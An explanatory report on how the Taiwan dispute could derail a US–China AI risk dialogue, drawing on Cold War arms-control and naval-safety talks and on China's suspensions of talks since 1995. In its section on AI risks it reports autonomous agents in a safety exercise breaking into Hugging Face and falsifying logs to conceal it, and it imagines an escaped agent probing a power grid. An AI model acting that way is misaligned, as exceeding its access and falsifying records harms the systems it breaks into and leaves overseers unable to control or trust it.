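# Taiwan and the US–China Dialogue on AI Risk

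## What the Taiwan dispute is and what the AI talks are about

American and Chinese officials have tried since 2023 to hold talks on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their governments have disagreed for much longer about Taiwan, a self-governing island of 23 million people that Beijing claims as Chinese territory. Beijing has repeatedly broken off talks on other matters to protest American dealings with Taiwan, most sweepingly in August 2022, when it announced eight countermeasures after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. It could do the same with AI talks, including the dialogue that President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to in September 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington calls this the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls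 it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

### Taiwan's status

The dispute dates from the Chinese civil war. The Qing Empire ceded Taiwan to Japan in 1895, and after Japan's defeat in 1945 the Republic of China (ROC), then the government of the mainland, took over the island. In 1949 the Communist Party won the civil war and founded the People's Republic of China (PRC). The ROC government retreated to Taiwan, where its ruling party, the Kuomintang (KMT), kept martial law in force until 1987. Taiwan held its first direct elections for parliament in 1992 and for president in 1996. Since 2000 the presidency has passed peacefully between the two main parties three times, according to *Taiwan* (2026), a US Congressional Research Service briefing updated in October 2026.

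President Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party has held office since May 2024. He regards Taiwan as a sovereign country that therefore has no need to declare independence, as The Standard's *Trump warns against Taiwan independence after China visit* explained. Two opposition parties control the legislature. The larger, the KMT, wants to lower tensions by engaging Beijing and is open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland. "Taipei" therefore means the elected government of the day, and many Taiwanese voters disagree with it about China.

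Beijing considers Taiwan an internal affair, a position it reiterated in the *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique* (1982, available online from the American Institute in Taiwan), and so regards foreign weapons for the island as interference. Xi has promised to "strive for peaceful reunification" but refuses to renounce force. Chinese officials also accuse Washington of using Taiwan as a "pawn" to "contain" China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* briefing on defence and military issues.

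For three decades Washington recognised the ROC as the government of all China. On 1 January 1979 it switched recognition to the PRC, broke off diplomatic relations with Taipei and gave notice that it would end their 1954 defence treaty. Three joint communiqués with Beijing set out the terms. In the Shanghai Communiqué, issued during President Richard Nixon's 1972 visit, each side wrote its own paragraph on Taiwan. In its paragraph, as published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China rejected "two Chinas", an independent Taiwan and the view that the island's status is undecided. The United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait considered Taiwan part of China, and said it did not challenge that position. The December 1978 communiqué established diplomatic relations. In the August 1982 communiqué, Washington said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan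 gradually, but set no date for ending them.

Members of Congress thought the switch left Taiwan exposed, so they set their own terms in the *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979). The act commits the United States to supplying Taiwan with enough defensive arms to protect itself, in quantities that the President and Congress decide "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan". It also declares that any attempt to settle the island's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, would be of "grave concern" to the United States. The United States conducts relations through the American Institute in Taiwan, formally a private nonprofit corporation, which does most of the work of an embassy. The act neither promises that the United States will fight for Taiwan nor rules it out, a silence that diplomats call strategic ambiguity.

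Before the 1982 communiqué came out, President Ronald Reagan had his officials reassure Taipei about what he had not conceded. Two declassified cables, which the American Institute in Taiwan has published, contain what became the Six Assurances. The United States had not agreed to:

- set a date for ending arms sales to Taiwan;
- consult Beijing before selling arms to Taiwan;
- mediate between Taipei and Beijing;
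- revise the Taiwan Relations Act;
- take a position on sovereignty over Taiwan;
- press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing, which it promised never to do.

The cables differ slightly. In July 1982 Washington said it had not agreed to take any position on sovereignty; by August it said it had not altered its position. The assurance about consultation matters most for talks with Beijing on any subject, because an American president who bargained with Xi over a particular arms package would at least strain it.

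### One-China policy, one-China principle

Beijing's one-China *principle* differs from Washington's similarly named one-China *policy*. The principle holds that there is only one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the PRC government alone represents the whole. The policy recognizes the PRC as the sole legal government of China but only "acknowledges" Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025) interprets "acknowledges" as stopping short of endorsement.

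The importance of one verb is debatable, and Lyle Goldstein of Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, doubts that it matters much. In *Target Taiwan* (2025), he points out that Franklin Roosevelt agreed at Cairo in 1943 that Japan should return the island to China, and that Harry Truman treated it as Chinese in January 1950. He concludes that American leaders accepted the claim whenever global rivalry did not cloud their judgment. But Truman reversed himself within six months, when the Korean War broke out, and Reagan's assurance on sovereignty came three decades later. Beijing asserts that every country with which it has diplomatic relations accepted its principle, and calls the principle a universal consensus. Congress has pushed back by urging the United States and European governments to emphasize publicly that their policies differ from it.

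Wording also matters in the dispute over Taiwan's independence. Bonnie Glaser, a Taiwan specialist, listed the standard American phrases in a paper for Brookings (2026). The United States "opposes" unilateral changes to the status quo by either side, and it "does not support" Taiwan independence. The first phrase applies to a Chinese invasion as much as to a declaration of independence by Taipei, while the second only withholds American backing for independence. If Washington said that it *opposed* independence, it would be working against the outcome Beijing most wants to prevent. In Business Standard's *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*, Jennifer Welch, a former China and Taiwan director on the US National Security Council, said the change would imply "an active effort to contain what Beijing sees as pro-independence forces". She expected Beijing to use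 it to weaken Taiwan's confidence in American support.

Xi put the request to President Joe Biden in November 2024 and to Trump at the White House in September 2026, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. A month later, the Trump administration had not commented on that account. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xinhua reported that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan independence. IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* identified this as the long-standing position. Trump has spoken more loosely elsewhere, telling Fox News in May that he was "not looking to have somebody go independent", which comes close to opposition in ordinary English. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress the following month that the policy had not changed.

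### What an AI risk dialogue would cover

Here, an AI risk dialogue means official talks between the US and Chinese governments on dangers from AI. Chip trade and joint research are separate subjects. Experts interviewed by Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected neither technological cooperation nor a comprehensive set of rules. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a modest agenda in a speech on 10 November 2026. The two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgment in command, and alert each other to serious incidents.

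The dangers on such an agenda are roughly accidents, misuse and loss of control. As an example of an accident, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described to VOA an unintended AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Misuse means that a person uses a working system to do harm, as when a terrorist group gets a model's help in making a biological weapon. Biological misuse was among the background concerns when Bessent proposed an incident warning system to his Chinese counterpart, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which drew on the Russian broadcaster RT. Loss of control means that a system acts outside the limits its operators set and they fail to stop it in time. VOA's example, from a Reuters report, involves autonomous agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction. In a safety exercise, nearly 700 of them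 running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

Real cases will not divide so neatly. The Hugging Face break-in could be classed as an accident, since it grew out of a test. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, speaking to VOA, used only two categories, one for accidents and unexpected behaviour during research and the other for deliberate attacks. As of late September, neither government had explained what would count as an AI incident, according to VietNamNet.

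The two rivals have reason to talk partly because an AI system can cause harm across borders, whoever built it. The stronger reason is the risk of mistaking an AI incident for a deliberate attack. If an agent escaped from an American company's test and began probing a Chinese power grid, it might look to the engineers defending the grid just like an attack by the US government, and Chinese leaders would have to decide within hours how to respond. A prompt warning from Washington could clear up the confusion, if Beijing believed it. Bessent said one purpose of the talks was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and Sisson thought that news of an incident touching nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

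Neither side has to give the other any technology for this, which suits Trump, who has said that he will not share American advances while the United States is ahead. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talk of cooperation. A warning can also reveal what a laboratory's systems can do, or how poorly it guards them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long a channel lasted would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. He added that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents.

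Taiwan matters to AI policy because its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. Developers train and run advanced AI on very large numbers of specialised processors, and companies such as Nvidia that design these processors mostly pay other companies to make them, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In a *Foreign Affairs* essay reproduced by the Bulgarian news site Fakti, Rebecca Lissner and Mira Rapp-Hooper write that factories in Taiwan make or package up to 97% of the world's high-performance logic chips. That figure is an upper bound and includes smartphone chips as well as AI chips, so it is not TSMC's share of the AI market. They name Nvidia, Amazon and Apple among TSMC's ten largest customers, and cite an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that a year-long blockade of the island could cost the world economy $2 trillion to $3 trillion.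 The United States also limits China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking tools and computing power. A crisis in the Taiwan Strait would thus threaten the supply of hardware that both countries' AI industries use, while the American controls give Beijing a grievance over AI that is unrelated to Taiwan's sovereignty.

### Halting talks as a protest

A government that is angry about an arms sale or an official visit can send ships and aircraft, as China has done around Taiwan with growing intensity since 2022, but this risks a collision that neither side wants. It can restrict trade, which also hurts its own firms. Or it can call off a meeting, which endangers nobody, does the government almost no harm, and is easy to reverse by agreeing to a new date. Calling off a meeting puts pressure on the other side only if that side values the talks. Beijing therefore gains more from threatening to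 close an AI channel the more openly Washington says it needs one.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan*, Beijing also cut off official communication with Taipei in 2016, after President Tsai Ing-wen declined to endorse the "1992 Consensus", under which both sides accept that there is one China but differ on what "China" means. Tsai served two full terms without endorsing it. A halt that is easy to reverse can still last for years if the other side will not make the concession that would end it. A halt can also harm the government that orders it. Beijing would lose little by closing a seminar on AI testing, but closing a line that carries warnings of runaway cyberattacks would leave its own hospitals and power grids less safe.

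Diplomats use the term **linkage** when a government makes progress in one area of talks depend on the other side's conduct in another. The United States has used it as well as China. In an internal memorandum of August 1982, since made public (*1982 Reagan Memo DECLASSIFIED*), Reagan made any reduction in arms sales to Taiwan conditional on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, and called this linkage "a permanent imperative of U.S. foreign policy". Xi links Taiwan to the relationship as a whole. He told Trump in September 2026 that prudence over Taiwan would lay a foundation for strategic cooperation. Goldstein states Beijing's case more strongly than Xi did in that remark, and argues that cooperation on a list of problems that includes controlling AI "would be impossible without the One China policy".

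**Compartmentalisation** is the opposite practice, in which governments keep one area of talks going whatever happens in the others. It lasts only as long as both sides keep to it.

A government **suspends** a dialogue when it announces a halt in protest. It gives a date and a grievance, and usually hints at what would bring the talks back. A dialogue **lapses** when nobody schedules the next meeting. Officials may have lost interest, changed jobs, or decided that the last round was a waste of time, and a government that wants to protest quietly can let a dialogue lapse on purpose. An outsider who knows only that the AI talks have stopped cannot tell whether the cause was Taiwan, chip controls or indifference.

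## US–Soviet talks during crises, 1963–1991

Between the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Soviet collapse in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear missiles, trade and the conduct of their navies while each armed the other's enemies in Asia and the Middle East. Several of these talks broke off during a crisis, and others continued through crises that were just as serious. Historians can usually work out why a negotiation stopped because Washington has since declassified many of its records.

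### Kissinger's case for linkage

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, Moscow was already offering to negotiate limits on long-range nuclear missiles. His predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, had tried to pursue any agreement that served both sides and keep it separate from disputes elsewhere. Nixon rejected this approach in a letter to his secretaries of state and defence on 4 February (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*). He thought that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another "cannot long be sustained simultaneously", and that Moscow would use arms talks as a "safety valve" if it could count on them whatever it did elsewhere. He therefore wanted to keep the option of not holding missile talks, and to time any talks according to progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations on Vietnam.

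Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained the reasoning to reporters two days later. In the 1950s, he said, the common view was that political settlements had to come before arms settlements. A later school, to which he had belonged, treated the arms race as a separate problem. About ten years of negotiation followed, with some successes such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet weapons and tension both increased. He could hardly think of an incident in the past two decades in which the balance of arms had raised the danger of war, but he could think of many that grew out of political quarrels. An arms agreement that ignored these quarrels might therefore make them safer to pursue without ending them.

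Nixon soon qualified the doctrine. On 19 February he told congressional leaders that progress on one front was not "a condition" of progress on the other. His letter had also allowed that it might be sound to insulate practical matters, such as cultural or scientific exchanges, from conflicts elsewhere. Exchanging warnings about AI accidents would arguably be such a practical matter. It would also be a safety valve, but Kissinger's argument is weakest on this point, because people who set up emergency lines expect the quarrels to go on and want to make them safer.

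Another drawback of linkage was that Moscow could use it too. According to the Office of the Historian, Johnson pressed for a strategic arms agreement during his last two years in office, and Soviet leaders delayed it by tying it to settlements in the Middle East and Vietnam. They got neither settlement. A government that delays talks this way must also accept whatever happens in the meantime, and in the late 1960s both sides were building missiles quickly.

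### Missile talks after Prague and Kabul

In August 1968 Johnson came within a day of announcing a summit with the Soviet Union. In a letter that Moscow prepared that month, the Soviet premier, Kosygin (1968), proposed opening missile negotiations in Geneva on 30 September. The White House planned to announce on the morning of 21 August that Johnson would visit the Soviet Union, probably in early October. On the evening of 20 August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, came to the Cabinet Room and read out a message that Soviet troops had orders to enter Czechoslovakia, whose Communist leaders had been relaxing censorship. The message ended with a hope that these events would not harm Soviet–American relations, according to the transcript, printed as *Summary of Meeting* (1968) in Foreign Relations of the United States. Johnson said he would study the message in the morning, then asked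 about the planned announcement of his visit.

The announcement never came. Dobrynin later told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Moscow still wanted progress on the matters under discussion, including strategic missiles, according to a telegram released by the CIA (1968). The invading government was therefore the one asking for compartmentalisation, as Kissinger's argument would predict. Johnson had believed in it too, but he could hardly fly to the Soviet Union while its tanks were in Prague. He did not give up at once. His adviser Walt Rostow gave Dobrynin a memorandum on 16 September, according to the document list in the Office of the Historian's *Strategic Arms Control and the Abortive Summit July-December 1968*. The idea of a summit lingered until late in the year, when President-elect Nixon opposed it. Pupyshev, in *Lyndon B. Johnson's 1968 Failed Visit to the USSR*, attributes the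 failure to the American election as well as the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began* (2019). That was more than thirteen months after the date Kosygin had proposed. The invasion caused only part of the delay. On the day Nixon took office, the Soviet Foreign Ministry said it was willing to talk, as Russian Life's *August 14, 2007* (2007) recounts, but Nixon then spent months on a policy review. Meanwhile, the United States was testing missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. It had first flown them four days before the invasion. Johnson's negotiators had not planned to propose a ban on these weapons, which casts doubt on critics' long-standing argument that earlier talks might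 have stopped them before either side deployed them.

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979, capping each side at 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. Many senators disliked it from the start. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to postpone its debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Neither country ratified it, but both governments said they would keep to the limits as long as the other did, and they largely did so for nearly seven years. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, accused Moscow of breaches, including a forbidden new type of missile. He mostly kept to the limits until November 1986, when the United States exceeded one of the ceilings by fitting cruise missiles to one more bomber.

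In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe in response to Soviet missiles aimed at the region, and to negotiate in the meantime. The West German parliament approved the deployment on 22 November 1983. The next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks on these medium-range missiles, and in December the Soviet side refused to set a date for the next round of talks on long-range ones. Nuclear talks resumed in a new format on 12 March 1985, when the first American missiles had been in Europe for more than a year and the deployment was still going on. The two sides removed their medium-range missiles only under a treaty signed in December 1987.

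None of these halts won what the protesting government wanted. Soviet troops stayed in Czechoslovakia until the end of the Cold War and in Afghanistan until 1989, and the American missiles arrived on schedule. A government may still think the protest is worth making for the sake of its allies or voters. Keeping talks going does not guarantee a result either. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had been discussing troop cuts in Central Europe since 1973. The Soviet side also let those talks lapse in December 1983, but they resumed the following March. By July 1985 the delegates had held 422 plenary meetings, and the Los Angeles Times' *East, West Still in Standoff, Recess Talks on Troop Cuts* (1985) described agreement as about as far away as when the talks began.

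### Jackson–Vanik and the trade agreement

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement that would have given Soviet goods the same tariffs as those of most other countries. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik then proposed a law denying those tariffs to Communist countries that restricted emigration, mainly with Soviet Jews in mind. Kissinger, by now secretary of state, had been raising emigration with Moscow in private, and tried to find a compromise. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Anticipated Questions and Answers at Presidential Signing of the Trade Bill* includes the letters he and Jackson exchanged on 18 October 1974. Kissinger passed on Soviet assurances that officials would not punish people for applying to leave, but gave no target number. Jackson answered with a benchmark of 60,000 visas a year and published both letters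 the same day.

The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, protested this in a letter to Kissinger, which the Soviet news agency published in December while Congress was still debating the bill. Kissinger complained that he should have been warned. According to Dobrynin's record of the conversation, in the University of Maryland's digital archive, he replied that the legislation was "an open attempt to interfere in our internal affairs". Brezhnev made the same complaint in a letter to President Gerald Ford. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Ford that, according to an FBI source close to the American Communist Party, the letter also threatened that Moscow might begin raising the treatment of Black Americans if Washington persisted.

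Ford signed the Trade Act on 3 January 1975. The Soviet government told Washington on 10 January that it would not put the 1972 trade agreement into force, and Kissinger announced this on the 14th. Moscow also said it would repudiate any American statement that it had given assurances about emigration. The dates come from Ultimate70s' *Tuesday January 14, 1975* (1975), a digest of *New York Times* stories.

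Jackson disputed the reason. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Jackson Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development*, he said that Soviet leaders had wanted billions of dollars in American credit for oil and gas projects and withdrew when Congress restricted it. More than 100 Soviet Jews made much the same argument in an open letter, blaming a separate $300 million limit on government-backed credits that Senator Adlai Stevenson III had added. This is plausible, since credit mattered more than tariffs to a country with few manufactured goods to sell. But Moscow had objected to the emigration terms before Congress passed the law, so both the credit limit and the emigration terms probably contributed.

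JTA's *Kissinger Congress Approval of Trade Act* reported that Kissinger blamed Congress for linking trade to emigration "openly", which he said had cost Washington its economic leverage and sharply reduced emigration. He did not conclude that linkage itself was a mistake. Almost 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1973 and about 13,000 in 1975, which fits his account. But more than 51,000 left in 1979, when the law was still in force, and many historians think Moscow let them go to help SALT II through the Senate. If so, Soviet leaders would concede on emigration to get something they wanted, provided that nobody made them announce it.

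The damage was limited to trade. In a letter quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Ford told Brezhnev on 9 January, the day before the Soviet notice, that the European security conference "must in my view be brought to a successful conclusion". The two men signed the conference's final document in Helsinki that August, and their negotiators continued to work on SALT II.

### The Moscow summit, the hotline and the navies

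North Vietnam invaded the South with Soviet weapons at the end of March 1972, while Nixon was preparing to visit Moscow. By the logic of his 1969 letter, Nixon should have made the visit depend on Soviet help in Vietnam. Safire, one of his speechwriters, said Nixon's version of linkage that spring "made a model of a DNA molecule look simple". Dobrynin wrongly assumed that the summit would restrain the president from major action against Hanoi, as the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has documented. On 8 May Nixon announced that the United States was mining Haiphong and North Vietnam's other harbours.

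Nixon landed in Moscow on 22 May, two weeks later. (Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, put the gap at three weeks.) On 26 May he and Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements, one limiting defences against missiles and the other freezing the number of launchers for five years. Brezhnev had a lot to lose by cancelling. Nixon had visited Beijing in February, and a snub from Moscow might have pushed the Americans closer to China. West Germany was about to ratify treaties accepting the postwar borders in Eastern Europe, which the Soviet Union had sought for 25 years. The summit was also a chance for the Soviet Union to be treated as America's equal. It went ahead because the Soviet leaders chose to tolerate the mining, and Nixon had taken a risk, since he could not have been sure that they would.

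The freeze agreement's withdrawal clause also did a little to keep it separate from other disputes. According to the text reproduced by the National Academies, either side could withdraw on six months' notice, but only over "extraordinary events related to the subject matter" of the agreement, so a war in Asia did not qualify. Nothing could have forced a government to respect this limit, but one that withdrew would have had to give its reasons in writing.

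The hotline was older than either agreement. The two governments agreed to set it up on 20 June 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It used teleprinters because written messages left less room for mistranslation and gave the reader time to think. Kosygin first used it in earnest on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, to tell Johnson that Moscow wanted the fighting stopped. A White House spokesman said Johnson did not use it over Czechoslovakia (The Press, *U.S. Cautious on Soviet Invasion*, 1968). In July 1984, eight months after the Soviet walkout from Geneva, the two governments agreed to add a facsimile link so that they could send maps and charts. The hotline did not depend on meetings, so neither side could protest by refusing to attend.

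Warships were the other source of accidents. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships shadowed, blocked and sometimes bumped each other. Washington proposed talks in March 1968 and Moscow accepted in November 1970, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It dates the second round, held in Washington, to 17 May 1972, nine days after Nixon announced the mining of Haiphong. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May. It set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together and forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. It also required an annual review meeting, hosted by each country in turn. The first review began in Washington on 14 May 1973, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* by the naval historian Winkler (2016).

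The hardest test of the Incidents at Sea agreement came in the spring of 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The USS *Harlan County*, an American landing ship, was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the United States counted six Soviet violations of the agreement between 11 and 18 April, followed by two more incidents. The chief of naval operations considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May, and a senior admiral asked the Pentagon to approve a ninety-day delay. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022), a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, settled the matter by pointing out that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and demand to renegotiate, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The American delegation went but refused the usual lavish outings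 to show its displeasure. Soviet officers kept reminding the Americans that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

Reviews in the next three years were cordial, though the hospitality stayed modest. In 1981 the Americans took their Soviet visitors to a hardware and garden store in Virginia. Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well". He said that when a kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review and it stopped. He also said that after the Soviets complained about how US Navy aircraft approached their bombers, the Navy changed its approach. Lehman was defending his own service's agreement, but he was a hawk who wanted a much larger fleet to confront the Soviet one, and had no obvious reason to flatter Moscow.

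In March 1985 a Soviet sentry shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer in East Germany. Moscow neither apologised nor paid compensation, so the Pentagon cut the social programme for that summer's US–Soviet review of safety at sea, and the Soviets then cancelled the review. A wire report in the Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*, noted that this was the first review not held on schedule. Both sides called the talks important and promised to find another date. An editorial in the same newspaper, *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, blamed Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger for the change of programme. The reviews later resumed, and American and Russian officers were still holding them in July 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea.

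### What the lasting channels had in common

The naval talks had several advantages over SALT. Officers who knew the same dangers at sea met directly, in what Lehman, quoted by FAS, called a "functional navy-to-navy process". The agreement also avoided one of the most secret subjects, since at American insistence it set no rules for encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. It also required a meeting every year, so in May 1980 Cifrino could ask the admirals to justify staying at home. Without that requirement, somebody in the Pentagon would have had to justify sending a delegation to Moscow.

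The 1972 summit, the hotline and the naval agreement were all useful to both governments at the moment of crisis, and neither government could replace them quickly. Talks did not have to be held between officers or on a fixed schedule to survive a crisis, since the two leaders held the summit themselves, in public, and the hotline had no calendar. The hotline and the naval agreement also required very little of either side. As FAS notes, the naval rules did not affect the size or weaponry of either fleet, so a president could continue them without giving senators a concession to attack. SALT II required much more and was much easier to give up. An AI dialogue that only passed on warnings would be closer to the naval talks, while one that tried to limit what laboratories may build would be closer to SALT.

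### Where the analogy fails

No Soviet claim resembled Beijing's claim to Taiwan. The nearest case was the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, which Washington never recognised. But Soviet forces controlled all three countries and the United States sent them no weapons, so the disagreement could lie dormant for decades. Washington does arm Taiwan, under the Taiwan Relations Act. Beijing's grievance returns with each new arms package, whereas an invasion like that of Afghanistan eventually ends.

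Soviet leaders tolerated American attacks on an ally, and held the 1972 summit despite the attack on Haiphong. In 1975 they rejected a trade agreement over American laws on Soviet emigration, which they called interference in their domestic affairs, and the two countries did not sign another until June 1990. In 1983 they broke off arms talks over American missiles that could reach Soviet territory. Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory, so the rejection of the trade agreement is probably a better guide to Chinese behaviour than the 1972 summit.

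The naval model may not transfer to China either, although Washington and Beijing did sign a looser maritime safety agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), in 1998. The Soviet fleet sailed every ocean, so Soviet and American captains needed protection from each other's ships equally. China's navy has mostly met American ships close to the Chinese coast, where Beijing would rather they did not sail, and rules that make these encounters safer also make it easier for American ships to keep coming. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* summarises an American legal argument against copying the 1972 agreement, and also objects that China's conduct in the South China Sea is inconsistent with it. Chinese officials would dispute that, but it is a reason Washington might not want such an agreement either.

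Rough nuclear parity gave both superpowers a reason to negotiate limits. Soviet leaders put off talks in the mid-1960s, when they were far behind in long-range missiles. By 1972 they had about 1,600 land-based launchers to the Americans' 1,054, though the United States had more warheads, and a freeze suited both. Each side could also count the other's silos from space, which is partly why the SALT II limits held without ratification. Today, China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what a model inside it can do. Parity mattered less for emergency warnings. Moscow agreed to the hotline in 1963, when the United States had several times as many long-range missiles and bombers.

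## How Beijing came to suspend talks over Taiwan, 1995–2023

The United States used this tactic before China did. After the Tiananmen killings of June 1989, it stopped military contacts with China and arms sales to it. It did not send a senior Pentagon official to renew the contacts until November 1993. In May 1995 Washington gave Taiwan's president a visa, and Beijing began calling off meetings.

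### A visa for Lee Teng-hui

Lee Teng-hui wanted to attend a reunion at Cornell University, where he had earned his doctorate. The Clinton administration had assured Beijing that such a visit would go against American policy, but Congress pressed for it, and the White House approved the visa on 22 May 1995. The political scientist Robert Ross notes in *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* that the decision reversed more than 25 years of diplomatic precedent.

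Beijing raised the pressure in steps. The commander of its air force went home from a tour of the United States the same day, five days early. The following Sunday, the Foreign Ministry postponed talks on nuclear cooperation and the spread of missile technology, along with visits by two American officials working on these issues. The Los Angeles Times' *China Halts Talks With U.S. Over Taiwan Dispute* described this as the fourth retaliation in a week. Beijing also cancelled a trip to Washington by its defence minister, Chi Haotian. Western diplomats in Beijing still thought the response fairly mild, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Class Reunion That Might Shake US Ties With China*.

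President Bill Clinton called in the Chinese ambassador, Li Daoyu, to tell him that the one-China policy had not changed. Li replied that Lee's visit had "gravely harmed" relations, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1995). Beijing recalled Li a week after Lee's speech at Cornell. It also punished Taipei by suspending a second round of talks between the two unofficial bodies that handle business across the strait, according to *Sino-US ties* (Chen, 1995).

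In July 1995 China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), test-fired short-range ballistic missiles into the East China Sea. In March 1996, just before Lee won Taiwan's presidential election, the PLA fired four more into waters near the island's two main ports, and the United States sent two aircraft carriers to the area.

Chi Haotian reached Washington in December 1996, about eighteen months late. The delay could not undo Lee's trip, but in Shanghai in June 1998 Clinton said publicly that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence, "two Chinas", or Taiwan's membership in international bodies that require statehood. Beijing had wanted such an assurance, and it is probably the closest any of these protests came to winning a concession. American officials maintained that he was only restating existing policy.

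### The maritime agreement of 1998

During Chi's visit the Pentagon gave him a draft agreement on safety at sea. It wanted one partly because of an encounter in October 1994, when an American carrier group tracked a Chinese nuclear submarine in the Yellow Sea and the PLA sent fighters towards the American aircraft. A Chinese official later warned the US naval attaché over dinner that next time the PLA would shoot. When Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, visited China in December 1997, a Chinese naval officer asked what he had been thinking during the strait crisis. Prueher answered, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number".

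The two defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in Beijing on 19 January 1998. It did less than its American backers had hoped. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, which runs to January 2015, describes it as an agreement "to talk about talking". It arranged meetings about safety at sea and in the air, but contained no rules for encounters between ships or aircraft and no procedure for communicating in a crisis. Its preamble, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists as *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America*, begins by recognising the principles of the three joint communiqués, which address Taiwan, so an officer could cite it to link maritime safety to the island.

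The first real test of crisis communication came over the South China Sea, not Taiwan. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided there with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane. The American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan Island, where the PLA held them for 11 days. Prueher, by then ambassador in Beijing, had many contacts he could telephone, but neither the Foreign Ministry nor the PLA answered or returned his calls in the first hours.

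The meetings that did take place showed why the two sides valued them differently. At a session in Honolulu in October 2010, the American officers complained of dangerous interceptions by Chinese ships and aircraft. The Chinese officers denied that an accident was possible and said that any collision would be the United States' fault for being there. Kurt Campbell, a former Pentagon and State Department official, believed that Chinese strategists, unlike their American counterparts, deter an opponent by keeping him uncertain. If so, meetings that make Chinese behaviour more predictable weaken that deterrent.

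The Chinese navy has since spoken more warmly of the talks. After a round in November 2025, it said both sides agreed that the mechanism had reduced misunderstandings and helped them avoid misjudgments, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, which Prueher led when it had an older name, cautioned in its account of an earlier round that the talks "are not designed to resolve areas of disagreement".

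### The freezes of 2008 and 2010

Beijing imposed a smaller freeze in 2007. After the Bush administration notified Congress of two sets of arms sales to Taiwan, Beijing refused to hold the MMCA meeting due that October. In November it turned away from Hong Kong two minesweepers in distress and the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*, whose sailors' families were waiting there to spend Thanksgiving with them. Yet the same month it agreed in principle to a telephone link between the two defence ministries, which the Pentagon had first requested in 2004. The MMCA meeting took place in February 2008.

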